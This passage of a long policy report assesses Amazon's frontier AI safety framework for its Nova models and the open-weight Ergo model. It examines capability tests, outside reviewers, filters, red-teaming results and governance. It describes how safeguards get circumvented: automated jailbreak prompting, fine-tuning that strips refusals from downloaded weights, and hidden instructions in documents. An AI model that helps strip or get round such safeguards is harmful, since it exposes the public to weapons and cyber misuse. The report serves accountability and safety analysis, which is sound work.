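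Amazon's framework thanks METR for feedback on a draft, so METR may have commented on the threshold against which it judged Nova. This raises a minor concern about its independence. METR says it accepts no payment for its evaluations, and its comparison of company policies recorded that Amazon had no condition for halting development. It has also disagreed publicly with another developer, saying in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. METR published both the original review and an updated one, with an appendix on how it had worked.

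METR's agreement on Nova therefore gives Amazon's verdicts some support, but the support would be stronger if METR had published its own review of each model in the same detail.

### Whether the tests measured full ability

Promise 4 commits Amazon to maximal capability evaluations, and Amazon told the OECD that it tests the Nova models with "maximal capability assessments".

The framework cites a short guide to these terms, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. According to the guide, testers generally run a maximal capability evaluation before the developer adds safety guardrails, and may use any available tool, including further training, better instructions and supporting software.

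By that standard, several of the Premier tests were not maximal. On one Cybench challenge, a content filter stopped Premier from producing the final step after it had outlined a correct attack. Filters and refusals also contributed to the result when Amazon's security teams tested the model. METR noted that filters had been active in the simulations and recommended that Amazon repeat certain probes with them switched off, to rule out that the model had only appeared weak. Amazon has not reported doing so.

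Amazon's explanation of Premier's low Cybench score further weakens the score as evidence of what the model can do. Krishna and other Amazon staff wrote that its failures on the cryptography challenges probably reflected "alignment-driven behavior rather than a gap in technical knowledge". If so, safety training held Premier back, and its one solved challenge in 40 underestimates what it could do for someone who got around that training. Yet in the same paper they use the score as evidence that Premier's greater knowledge had not made it better at carrying out attacks. These claims cannot both be right, and Amazon could find out which one is by repeating the benchmark with a version of the model that does not refuse, the kind of test OpenAI has committed to.

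Amazon also scored Premier on whether it solved each challenge "in a single response". The transcripts show the model running several commands in a row, so this probably means one attempt per challenge. An attacker can try many times. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

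A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its attempts are not fully independent and the true gain from extra attempts would be smaller. But a single attempt cannot establish the limit of its ability.

One good defense of Amazon is that customers can reach Premier only through its servers, so a test with the filters on shows what a real attacker would face. The Forum's guide somewhat supports this, since it says testers should have a realistic attacker in mind, such as someone misusing a company's online service. But Amazon's framework evaluates safeguards separately. If testers leave the filters on from the start, they can't tell a weak model from a well-protected one, and the framework requires extra safeguards only when the underlying model is dangerous.

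The second reply is stronger. METR judged that modest improvements in elicitation, such as better instructions or a little further training, would be unlikely to change its conclusion about Premier. The RE-Bench runs make this easy to accept, since no plausible amount of elicitation would enable a model whose submissions crash to replace a research team. The missing maximal tests therefore make little practical difference for AI research.

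METR did not make the same judgement about cyberattacks, and no other outside reviewer appears to have. Amazon's scores show that help makes more difference in the cyberattack tests. Guidance alone raised Pro and Premier from one solved challenge to three, and Nova 2 Lite from four to six. Zhang and colleagues also found that the software around a model changed its results, and that the effect varied between models. None of this suggests that Premier was close to the cyber threshold, but exactly how close it was is unknown.

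Nova 2 Lite probably had a fairer test. The three phases at Hack The Box gave it increasing help, and Amazon tried several reasoning settings on Cybench. METR received information about elicitation, although its conclusion covered only AI research. But Krishna and colleagues did not say whether the filters were off. They also described the model's behaviour when it met security barriers in one challenge as "responsible security testing practices". A tester trying to measure the model's full ability would have tried to overcome that restraint.

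On this evidence, the first half of promise 4, the maximal capability evaluation, is "partly kept" for Premier because Amazon ran evaluations but left protections on in some of them. For Nova 2 Lite, it "cannot be checked from outside". A sentence in the model card saying which protections were off during each test would settle it.

### What the outside reviewers agreed to

In both detailed papers, Amazon wrote that "external reviewers concur" that the model is safe for public release with its current protections. The published evidence does not support a claim that broad.

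METR's statement on Nova 2 Lite covers only one threshold. It does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or whether Amazon should release the model, and Amazon's paraphrase of the Premier review is equally limited. Nemesys assessed only CBRN risks, and it found a worrying biological ability in Premier and a meaningful radiological uplift from Nova 2 Lite. According to Amazon's description of their roles, neither firm assessed the cyber threshold, so there is no outside verdict on cyber risk.

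Amazon may have received more from its reviewers than it published. The July 2025 paper says that Amazon shares prompts and answers with outside assessors to get their "final assessment" of whether a model is safe for release. If Nemesys or METR gave such an assessment, either could easily confirm it.

Amazon makes a similar unsupported inference in both launch reports, stating that the model is below the AI research threshold and "therefore suitable" for deployment, but a model could be below that threshold and above one of the others. In the Nova 2 report, Amazon also attributes the conclusion to "current assessments with METR", which it says covered both Lite and Pro, but METR's published statement names only Lite. Amazon has not published METR's view of Pro, the stronger of the two.

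## Are the safeguards tested, and do they hold when customers can change the model?

Amazon's framework lists six kinds of protection, but Amazon has published test results relevant to only two of them, training the model to refuse and filters around the model. Nearly all of those results concern Nova Premier. The protections depend on Amazon keeping control of the model. Nova Forge gives customers part of that control, and Ergo gives nearly all of it to anyone who downloads the model.

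### Six protections and the evidence for them

Amazon presents the list as examples of what it already did in 2025, so these are standard measures rather than extra ones for dangerous models. If a model reached a threshold, Amazon would have to apply "appropriate" safeguards, but it does not say what it would add to the standard set. It responded to the radiological finding with stronger filters and more monitoring, which gives some idea of what it might add.

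| Protection | What Amazon says it does | Published evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data review | Finds and removes data that could lead to unsafe behaviour | No measurements found |
| Alignment training | Trains the model on example answers and human feedback so that it declines harmful requests | Tests of Premier's refusals |
| Input and output filters | Block or rewrite harmful prompts and answers | The same tests, which cover filters and training together |
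| Resistance to harmful fine-tuning | Trains models so that customers' further training does not easily undo the alignment training | No test results found |
| Incident response | Staff pass on and fix reported problems, including ways around the refusals | No figures found |
| Security of parameters and guardrails | Encryption, restricted access, monitoring | Descriptions of the controls |

The review of training data should be the most durable protection, because nobody can switch it off later. Amazon has not said how much data it removes or whether removal makes a model less dangerous. Premier scored 84% on the biology questions in the WMDP benchmark, which suggests that a good deal of knowledge close to the dangerous kind stayed in the training data. This may be deliberate, since much of it is ordinary biology that medical customers need, but it leaves Amazon relying on its other protections.

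Filters are the easiest protection to improve, since Amazon can change them without retraining the model. According to Amazon's report to the OECD, the system for Nova Micro, Lite, Pro and Premier filters the customer's prompt, adds any material the customer has asked for (such as passages from a company's documents), generates an answer, and filters that answer before returning it. Because the material is added after the first filter, the model or the second filter would have to catch any malicious instructions hidden in a document.

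Amazon could run a simple test of resistance to harmful fine-tuning by training a copy of the model on harmful answers and counting how often it complies with dangerous requests before and after. Amazon appears never to have published such a test for a Nova model, although this protection matters most to a business that sells customisation.

Amazon describes its security controls in some detail. Staff must belong to an approved group and use a physical security key to work with model data, and Amazon encrypts the model copies it saves during training. Its key management service has a certificate under FIPS 140-2, an American government standard for cryptographic equipment. Amazon also has a strong commercial reason to guard the parameters of a model it doesn't want to give away. But a list of controls does not show whether they would stop a skilled thief or a dishonest employee. Promise 6,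 which covers the security of models that reach a threshold, is rated "cannot be checked from outside". It may never have applied, and outsiders would probably learn of a failure only if a theft became public.

### Whether a model below the thresholds needs a safeguards evaluation

In one part of the framework, Amazon makes the safeguards evaluation depend on finding a dangerous capability. But in the governance section, it promises both capability and safeguards evaluations for every frontier model, and says that models "may not be publicly released unless safeguards are applied".

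The governance section is the better guide, because it sets out what putting the framework into practice "will require". Testing the protections on every model also makes practical sense, because capability tests can miss abilities, as they may have done for Premier when filters were active during testing. If Amazon wrongly concludes that a model is below a threshold, only the standard protections would keep a malicious customer from using the dangerous ability.

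Amazon's standard is whether malicious actors can *reliably* draw out the ability. A tester could test this by taking requests that experts consider dangerous, trying to get each one answered using an attacker's methods, and reporting the share that succeeded within a fixed number of attempts. Amazon has published no results in that form for any Nova model. For Premier, it has published two more general tests by outside firms.

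### Two outside tests of Nova Premier's refusals

Amazon's *Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier's safety* reports tests by PRISM Eval, which makes software that automatically attacks AI models, and ActiveFence, a safety and security company whose staff tested the model by hand.

PRISM's software sends a model increasingly sophisticated prompts until it produces harmful content, then records how many attempts that took. A higher number means a more resistant model. The categories of harmful content included weapons, violent and non-violent crime, defamation and hate. The tests were "black-box", meaning here that the developer could not see the prompts, so Amazon could not have prepared Nova for them.

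ActiveFence's testers gave each model the same prompts, spread across Amazon's eight responsible AI categories, which include safety, fairness and privacy. Amazon reported how often each model was flagged, so a lower figure is better.

| Model | Average attempts before harmful content (PRISM) | Flag rate (ActiveFence) |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 52 | Not reported |
| Nova Premier | 43 | 12.0% |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 37.7 | Not reported |
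| Claude 3.7, with extended reasoning | 11.5 | Not reported |
| Claude 3.7 | 9.9 | 20.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.5 | Not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | Not reported | 22.4% |

Premier came second in PRISM's test, behind Amazon's older and weaker Nova Pro, although Amazon wrote that Premier "comes out on top" in both exercises. Premier beat every rival company's model, most of them by a wide margin, which is good evidence that Amazon's general protections were competitive in 2025.

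PRISM's average is weaker evidence about severe risks because it combines weapons with all the other categories. Amazon picked out hate speech and defamation as Nova's particular strengths, so the average may overstate how well Premier resists questions about weapons. Premier's results on Nemesys's prompts suggest the same problem. It directly answered 61% of the biology prompts that experts wanted it to refuse, far worse than its 12% flag rate with ActiveFence. The two figures don't conflict, because they come from different prompts and standards, but the 61% figure is more relevant to the CBRN threshold.

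The average of 43 also means that PRISM's software usually got through eventually. A program can send 43 prompts in minutes, so the protection depends on Amazon noticing the attempts and stopping the customer. Amazon told the OECD that it continuously monitors its models after release with automated detection, but also that Bedrock does not store or review customers' prompts. Both could be true if software checks each prompt as it arrives and records the alarms but not the text. Amazon has not said whether it would notice a customer who rephrased the same dangerous question forty times.

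Amazon did not give the number of prompts that ActiveFence used, which affects how much the gaps mean. With 100 prompts for each model, the gap of 8.6 percentage points between Premier and Claude 3.7 would be within the margin of error, which would be about 10 points. With 500, the margin would be

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{500} + \frac{0.206 \times 0.794}{500}} \approx 4.5 \text{ points,}$$

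and the gap would probably be real. All three flag rates come out exactly with 500 prompts, though other totals would also fit. Nor did Amazon report how often the models refused harmless requests. A model that refused everything would have scored a perfect 0% with ActiveFence.

Amazon chose the firms and published the results itself, and both firms had reasons to please it. PRISM's chief executive, Nicolas Miailhe, said in Amazon's post that the firm wanted a long-term partnership and hoped to make its tool available to developers. Alice's *Validate Model Safety and Benchmark Against Competitors for Responsible Deployment* (2026), a case study on a security firm's marketing site, describes what appears to be the ActiveFence exercise. It quotes an Amazon manager, Rahul Gupta, as saying the work ensured that "the model could be deployed with greater confidence", but Amazon's post attributes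 the same words to Guy Paltieli of ActiveFence. At least one of these endorsements was probably marketing copy, though none of this makes the scores wrong.

The timing is also unclear. According to Alice, it tested the models before the public release and its results informed Amazon's decisions. In its account of PRISM's test, Amazon described Pro and Premier as "recently released", which suggests the comparison may have come after the launch, too late to count as a pre-deployment evaluation.

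The second half of promise 4, evaluating the safeguards, is therefore rated "partly kept" for Premier. Amazon had outside firms test the protections and published figures, but the tests covered general harms and at least one may have been late. For Nova 2 Lite, the rating is "cannot be checked from outside", because Amazon strengthened that model's protections after the radiological finding but has published no scores for how well they then worked.

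### What Nova Forge lets customers change

Most customers who adapt an AI model start with a finished one and train it a little further on their own examples. Amazon designed its protection against harmful fine-tuning for this situation, where Amazon has already completed alignment training and a customer tries to undo it.

Nova Forge lets customers start much earlier in Nova's development. At launch, Amazon offered them saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, from three stages. A pre-trained checkpoint has learned from a huge amount of general data, while later checkpoints have had more specialised training. At every stage, customers can mix their own data with datasets that Amazon has selected. They can also set up simulated environments in which the model learns by trial and error. In Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025), Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said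 that customers kept asking for "a frontier model that actually just understands my data".

Developers generally do most alignment training late, so a customer who starts from a pre-trained checkpoint gets a model that has had little of it. Whether the finished variant refuses dangerous requests then depends heavily on what the customer does next. Making alignment training resistant to fine-tuning doesn't help if that training hasn't happened yet.

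Ordinary commercial customisation can change both what a model refuses and what it can do. Customers can have good reasons to want different refusals. Reddit uses its variant to moderate content, and a moderation model that refused to read threats or abuse would be useless. Nimbus Therapeutics, a drug developer, was another early customer, and a model trained on drug-discovery data might become better at some of the chemistry that also matters for weapons. Nothing suggests that either company has done anything dangerous.

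In the launch announcement, Amazon offers customers a "responsible AI toolkit" that "allows them to implement safety controls", which presents these controls as optional. Amazon does not say there which of Nova's own filters stay on, who may loosen them, or whether anyone tests a customer's finished variant for dangerous abilities. It says customers can deploy their variants on Bedrock with the same security, scalability and privacy as other models, but security here protects a customer's data and does not restrict what a model will answer.

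The framework does not clearly cover customer-trained variants either. It applies to frontier models "developed by Amazon", and Amazon describes a Forge variant as the customer's "own frontier model". Promise 2 requires Amazon to re-test a deployed model before a major update, but a customer who trains a variant is not updating Amazon's model. Customers could therefore add a great deal of new training to Nova without triggering another test. Krishna and colleagues tested the finished Nova 2 Lite, so their results are weaker evidence about a variant that branched off before the model was finished.

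Amazon still has an important safeguard because the variants run on its servers. eWeek's *Here's Everything AWS Announced at re:Invent 2025* (2025) points out that customers do not receive the parameters and cannot take their models elsewhere. eWeek meant this as a commercial drawback, but it also lets Amazon filter a variant's answers, shut it down, or test it before it goes into use. Amazon wouldn't need a new uplift study for each customer. It could run benchmarks that take less work, such as Cybench and the Virology Capabilities Test, on any variant trained on security or life-science data, and investigate further if the scores rose sharply.

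### Ergo and the loss of runtime protection

Amazon gave up this control over Ergo on 1 December 2026. Ergo is not a Nova model, but the framework covers every frontier model Amazon develops, and Amazon says it tested Ergo under the framework.

Amazon published very little about Ergo's safety test results at launch. In its announcement, reprinted in eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*, Amazon said it had tested the model for harmful content, behaviour when acting as an agent, and privacy. It said Ergo "consistently declines" harmful requests, including those disguised as fiction, but gave no scores. It also said that specialist firms had helped evaluate Ergo under the framework, but did not name them or state whether the model was below any threshold. For details, it referred readers to Ergo's service card and an "upcoming" Frontier Model Safety Report.

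The announcement is therefore less informative than the launch reports for Premier and Nova 2, which at least contained verdicts. If the service card gives a verdict, Amazon did about as much at launch as it had for Nova. The missing report matters more for Ergo than it would have for a Nova model, which Amazon could have withdrawn if a later test had found a problem. If California's Senate Bill 53 covers Ergo, a report published after the release would also be too late to comply.

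Amazon's list of risks has also changed. It named cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, which are in the 2025 framework, and "Loss of Control" and "Harmful Manipulation", which are not among the framework's thresholds. It did not mention automated AI research, though it may have treated that as part of loss of control. The four risks it named are the ones the European Union's Code of Practice asks signatories to assess for the largest models. Amazon has signed the code, so it probably tested Ergo with European rules in mind. It may be working from a newer version of the framework or from a separate document, but it did not say what level of manipulation or loss of control would have stopped the release.

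The filters on Bedrock are separate programs that Amazon runs on its own servers, before and after the model runs. They do not operate when someone downloads Ergo's parameters and runs the model on other machines. Amazon's page for the model on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the download, gives short commands for installing the necessary software and starting the model. A careful company would add its own filters, but an attacker would run the model without them.

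Alignment training is stored in the model's parameters, so it remains when customers receive them. But anyone who has the parameters can train the model further until it stops refusing, then pass the altered version on to people who lack the skill to make it themselves. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German article published the day after the release, reported that versions with the safety measures deliberately removed were already circulating on Hugging Face, although it did not name them.

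| Protection | Nova on Bedrock | Variant made with Nova Forge | Downloaded Ergo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data review | Covers Amazon's data | Covers Amazon's data; the customer adds more | Covers Amazon's data; anyone can add more |
| Alignment training | Complete | Depends on the starting point and the customer | Complete at release, but anyone can undo it |
| Filters | Amazon runs them | Customer has a toolkit; Amazon's launch announcement does not say which of its own filters stay on | Only if whoever runs the model adds them |
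| Incident response | Amazon can fix or withdraw the model | Amazon can cut off the variant | Amazon can release a new version but cannot recall the old one |
| Security of parameters | AWS holds them | AWS holds them | Anyone can have a copy |

Publishing the parameters also means that Amazon has kept its central promise only if Ergo is below every threshold. The framework requires a model above a threshold to have protections against extraction of the dangerous ability and unauthorised access to the parameters, and an open-weight model can't meaningfully have either. Ergo also needs to be below the thresholds after someone has removed its refusals and trained it on dangerous material, since an attacker would use that version. Amazon's announcement does not say whether the specialist firms tested such a version.

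Cyberattacks deserve the most attention. Nova 2 Lite could often recognise a software flaw but struggled to turn it into a working attack. Amazon built Ergo to complete long programming tasks without human help, and better programming could well enable it to build working attacks.

### How Amazon could defend the release

Amazon's best argument is that Ergo adds little to what attackers already have. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was already available to download, and it outscored Ergo on several tests in Amazon's comparison. On the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi scored 63.3 and Ergo 46.2. According to KIberblick, Kimi also led by 47 to 38 on an index from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. If Amazon includes rival models in its baseline, Ergo might provide almost no uplift.

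The argument is plausible, but it can't be confirmed without the missing test results. Ergo beat Kimi on Amazon's internal software-engineering test, 65.4 to 58.6, so it isn't weaker at everything. None of these benchmarks measure help with weapons or hacking. Kimi's availability also does not make it safe. If every developer justified its release by pointing to the last one, each could be right that its own release added little danger while the total danger kept growing.

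Amazon could also point to practical and legal obstacles. Even the smallest official version of Ergo is 626 gigabytes, and Mint reports that it needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips, while the full version needs sixteen. That rules out an ordinary home computer, but a criminal group could rent the machines. According to KIberblick, Amazon's licence bans attacks on other people's systems and deliberate circumvention of the model's safety measures. The ban gives Amazon grounds to act against an identifiable company, but it would hardly deter someone already planning a serious crime.

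The licence might help more with hosting companies. A company that offers Ergo to others over the internet needs a separate contract with Amazon if its group's total revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Amazon probably wrote this rule to protect its cloud business, but it could use the contracts to make large hosts add filters, and many people are likely to use the model through those hosts.

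Amazon wrote in its announcement that customers who self-host or fine-tune Ergo are responsible for testing and protecting their own deployments. Business Today's *Amazon unveils Ergo, its first open weight AI model* also reports this condition. The rule is sensible for a bank that runs Ergo on its own servers and wants its system to be safe, but it does nothing about a user who wants the system to be dangerous, which is the case the framework exists to address.

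Open weights do have one advantage for accountability. Anyone with the hardware can now test Ergo without Amazon's permission, on the exact model Amazon released and without filters. Outside researchers could remove the refusals, run Cybench many times, and compare the results with Amazon's verdict once it publishes one. They have never been able to do that with Nova. But if they found that Ergo had crossed a threshold, Amazon could not recall the model.

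### Executive sign-off and a change of leaders

Amazon's senior leaders are supposed to be the last check, but most of their duties under promises 7 and 8 begin only when a model reaches a threshold. For models below the thresholds, the framework says only that Amazon will review the results "during launch processes", not who will review them.

The testers' classification therefore determines whether executives must be told about a problem. Amazon classed Nova 2 Lite as below the threshold overall, so the framework did not require it to report the radiological finding to them. Amazon may have told them anyway. Somebody approved the stronger filters, but that person's name and rank are not public, and Amazon never promised to disclose them. Promise 8, which covers approval by senior leaders, is rated "cannot be checked from outside".

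The people in these jobs have changed since Amazon wrote the framework. Rohit Prasad, who led the group that built Nova, left at the end of 2025. Amazon put Peter DeSantis in charge of its AI models, chips and quantum computing, and Pieter Abbeel took over the research group that built Ergo.

The framework assigns duties to positions, so they should have passed to the new leaders automatically. But DeSantis's role worsens the existing conflict of interest. He is now responsible for the chips as well as the models, and Amazon used Ergo to demonstrate how fast its Trainium chips can run a model. A delay on safety grounds would hold up both. However, he also has the authority to impose a delay, and one executive is easier to hold responsible than several who can blame each other.

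Amazon is also under pressure to move quickly. At Ergo's launch, DeSantis said Amazon had needed to retool to "move at the pace" customers expect, Moore reports. Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* says Amazon built the model in about six months, while Amazon says building the underlying infrastructure took eleven months. Uplift studies with hundreds of volunteers are hard to fit into either schedule, though no public evidence shows that Amazon cut its tests short.

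Amazon has also not said whether the same team tested Nova and Ergo, or which executives approved Ergo's release. The framework has no separate procedure for open weights. Amazon could switch off a Nova model after releasing it, but it cannot switch off the copies of Ergo that people have already downloaded.

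## Who outside Amazon has checked, and why does Nova get so little scrutiny?

Outsiders have rated Amazon's safety documents several times, usually placing them near the middle of the field. But Nova lacks independent testing. The published tests of its dangerous abilities appear to come from Amazon or from reviewers it brought in, such as METR and Nemesys. The most likely reason for the lack of independent testing is that outside attention mostly goes to the strongest models, and Nova has never been among them. Amazon's large investments in Anthropic and OpenAI probably matter less, although they may contribute indirectly.

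### Which outside ratings include Amazon

Whether a rating covers Amazon depends mainly on how the raters chose their companies. Amazon has signed several voluntary pledges on AI safety, so raters who choose from a pledge's signatories include it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) wrote *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. They scored the twelve companies that had published a framework as promised in Seoul. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed an earlier set of promises to the US government.

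*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) selected developers of prominent models, aimed to cover different types of company, and included Amazon. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) selects companies first by capability, and its nine companies do not include Amazon.

| Rating | What the raters judged | Amazon's result | All rated companies |
|---|---|---|---|
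| Stelling and colleagues | Text of the safety framework | 18% | 8% to 34%, median 18% |
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of keeping the White House commitments | 66.7% | 13.3% to 83.3%, average 53.3% |
| Wan and colleagues | Openness about one leading model from each company (Nova Premier for Amazon) | Middle group, two points lower than in 2024 | 14 to 95 out of 100, average 41 |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices in six areas | Not graded | F to C+ |

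### What the ratings found

Stelling and colleagues checked each framework against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave equal weight to four areas. Amazon scored 11% for identifying risks, 16% for analysing and evaluating them, 23% for treating them and 21% for governance, which gives

$$\frac{11 + 16 + 23 + 21}{4} = 17.75 \approx 18\%.$$

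The 18% score was the median. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and a company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers describe their criteria as aspirational, because AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that airlines and nuclear operators built up over decades.

Amazon's weakest area was identifying risks, where the median was 16%. Its framework covers three risk areas and has no procedure for finding others. The researchers noted that Amazon suggests red teaming may turn up new risks, but no company scored above 10% for having a process to look for them. On governance, they found that only Anthropic clearly described an executive in charge of risk, and that three other companies, not including Amazon, mentioned a similar role.

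METR found that the same framework had eight of the nine elements it looked for. That sounds much better than SaferAI's result because METR recorded whether an element was present, while SaferAI's researchers marked down vague or optional wording.

SaferAI's score is little evidence of whether Amazon kept its promises, because Stelling and colleagues rated only the frameworks. Neither Amazon's large uplift study nor the missing report on Nova 2 Pro affected the score. To show that a company's conduct can differ from its framework, Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework promised to share test results. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so Amazon's score may have changed.

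Wang and colleagues did look for evidence of what companies had done. They broke the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public documents from each company that would support a "yes". Amazon earned 20, the same as Meta and five fewer than OpenAI. The search ended on 31 December 2024, a few weeks after Amazon unveiled Nova and before it published its framework, so the score is evidence only of how Amazon treated its earlier White House commitments.

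One part of that study bears on promise 6, which concerns the security of model parameters. The researchers asked three questions about it. Eleven companies met none of the three, and the best three companies met two each. Amazon was in neither group, so it must have met exactly one, as must the only other company left. The published average confirms this:

$$\frac{(3 \times 2) + (2 \times 1)}{16 \times 3} = \frac{8}{48} \approx 17\%.$$

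Amazon met one in three, which put it in the top five of 16. Its security could also be much better than it had documented, since a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences in detail.

### How open Amazon is with the raters

Amazon has cooperated with outside raters more than some companies with stronger reputations for safety. Wan and colleagues asked 23 developers to report on 100 points of transparency, and Amazon was one of only seven that agreed. Anthropic did not, so the researchers compiled its report themselves.

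Amazon has also improved. In 2023, it scored 12 out of 100, the lowest score any company has received in the index's three editions. By 2025, it was in a middle group with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that averaged 36. Its score fell by two points from 2024 to 2025, but this was probably an improvement in real terms, because the researchers had replaced more than half of the questions and made several others stricter. The average for all companies fell by 17 points over the same period.

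However, Amazon often declined to answer in its report. Stanford CRFM, the research centre that publishes the index, gave Amazon only 4 points on the first 25 questions, which cover training data and computing power. When asked how much computing went into training Nova Premier, Amazon replied, "We do not disclose compute values publicly." Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether California's Senate Bill 53 would cover a model like Premier.

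Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Amazon, Google and OpenAI no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, looked for a public summary of Nova 2's training data and could not find one.

None of this is directly about weapons or hacking, and a company could publish its full training data and still release a dangerous model. But the researchers' questions about what went into the model are among the few that Amazon has answered in writing for someone who then graded the answers.

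### Whether governments have tested Nova

Unlike these raters, a government institute can test the model itself, sometimes with access that ordinary customers don't have. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. Amazon belonged to the institute's consortium, but so did the other 15 companies they scored. Wang and colleagues did not count membership as sharing information with the government, because they found no evidence that companies shared anything confidential through the consortium.

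Amazon's two detailed papers on severe risks rely on METR and Nemesys for outside assessment, and neither organization is a government body. A government institute may have privately tested a Nova model since those papers, and neither it nor Amazon would have to announce the test. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any government has independently checked Amazon's verdicts.

Lack of access only partly explains the shortage of independent tests. Anyone with an AWS account can pay to use Nova 2 Lite, so a university group could repeat the Cybench test without asking Amazon for anything. With the filters on, a low score would prove little, but a score well above Amazon's 4 out of 40 would be important. Uplift studies, however, need hundreds of volunteers and expert graders, and few outsiders would spend that much on a model they don't consider dangerous.

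### Amazon as developer, investor and shop

In its report to the OECD, Amazon described itself as "both a developer and deployer of AI". It is also a major investor in two rivals, and press reports put its investment at $18 billion in Anthropic and $50 billion in OpenAI. These figures may include money Amazon has promised but not yet paid, because companies often make investments of this size in stages.

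Amazon sells both companies' models to its cloud customers and sells computing power to both companies. If a Bedrock customer chooses Claude over Nova, Amazon still earns from the sale, and it also gains as an investor if Anthropic grows. A company that sold only its own models would lose that customer.

This affects safety because Amazon's framework covers only models that Amazon develops. Claude falls outside it, even when it runs on Amazon's servers and the customer pays Amazon. The most capable models Amazon sells are therefore subject to other companies' safety policies. Someone researching the most dangerous model available through AWS would sensibly start with Anthropic's or OpenAI's documents rather than Amazon's.

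Amazon has less reason than its partners to take risks with its own models, because it profits from the strongest models whether or not it builds them. That could make it easier for Amazon to delay a Nova model on safety grounds, but it could also make Nova's safety work a low priority. There is no public evidence for either effect.

### What the competition authorities examined

Regulators in two countries have examined Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, but they did so to protect competition.

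In September 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify as a merger it could investigate. Anthropic's UK sales and the two companies' combined market share were both too small to give the authority jurisdiction. It therefore did not assess whether the partnership harmed competition.

Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission studied the Anthropic deal along with two similar partnerships and published a report in January 2025. They warned that such deals could limit other developers' access to computing power and skilled engineers, make it expensive for an AI company to change cloud provider, and give the cloud company sensitive technical and business information about its partner. In the report, they did not accuse Amazon of breaking the law.

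Both inquiries ended before Amazon published its safety framework in February 2025, so neither could have examined whether Amazon followed it. They also came before Amazon's investment in OpenAI. Their outcomes don't show that regulators looked into Nova's safety and were satisfied. Nor are the inquiries to blame for the lack of attention to safety, because testing models for weapons risks was never part of their job.

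### Nova's rank and the raters' rules

The best-supported explanation for the low scrutiny is that outsiders choose which models to examine by capability, and Nova trails the leading ones. The Future of Life Institute says its index focuses on companies that have the most capable models, or that once had them and are still investing heavily. It used the public Arena leaderboard as of 11 April 2026. It also wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

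Amazon meets none of the criteria, because Nova never led the field and several stronger American companies already represent North America. The Institute does not say why it left Amazon out, so this is an inference, but its published rule is enough to explain the omission.

The rule produces some odd results. The Institute kept DeepSeek in the index for another edition because the company had made sustained investments in advanced research, even though DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time. The index also grades Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, none of which has published a safety framework, and gave two of them an F. It does not grade Amazon, which has published one.

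Amazon would have had something to report on several of the Institute's 37 indicators, including controlled human uplift trials, outside testing before release, reporting to the OECD's Hiroshima scheme, and signing the European Union's code of practice and the Seoul pledge. It might still have received a poor grade, since the panel gave most companies low marks, but it probably would not have come last.

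Amazon's standing was higher in 2023, when the first version of the White House commitments listed Titan, an earlier Amazon model, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of the industry frontier. If higher-ranked developers get more attention, Amazon should have received a larger share of it then than it does now. Stanford did rate Amazon that year and gave it the record low score. That rating loosely fits the explanation, but one example cannot confirm it.

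### Business customers and invisible users

Amazon sells Nova mostly to other businesses, so the people affected by it often don't know they are using it. Someone whose post Reddit's moderation model removes has no obvious way to tell that the model is a variant of Nova. Consumer chatbots are much more visible because their users know which product they are using. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits against companies including OpenAI and Google, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves.

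Nova is documented to reach the public mainly through other companies' products. This may hide harms that would otherwise attract scrutiny, but that is an inference, and there may have been few harms. Bedrock does not store customers' prompts, so even Amazon may find it difficult to tell which is true.

A business focus does not seem to discourage transparency, however. The three highest scorers in Stanford's index (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) also sell mainly to businesses, and they averaged 78. One company that declined to take part told Wan and colleagues that this type of transparency was inappropriate for enterprise-focused firms. Amazon did not make that excuse. It scored in the middle because of what it chose to withhold. Its business customers could ask for more, since a bank building a service on Nova has more power to demand test results than a person using a free chatbot.

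### Bigger news elsewhere

Anthropic and OpenAI have given reporters and researchers far more to cover. In its July 2026 report, the Future of Life Institute describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for them without human help. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, within days of its release in June. By comparison, Nova 2 Lite solved four of the 40 hacking challenges Amazon gave it.

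Journalists have covered Nova mostly as a business story. Reports on Nova 2's launch compared its price with competitors' prices, and reports in July 2026 were about Amazon winding down most of its flagship models. Nobody has shown that coverage of Anthropic displaced coverage of Nova, though a reporter with limited time would presumably rather investigate Anthropic's Mythos than the appendix of a paper on Nova 2 Lite.

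### No obvious scandal

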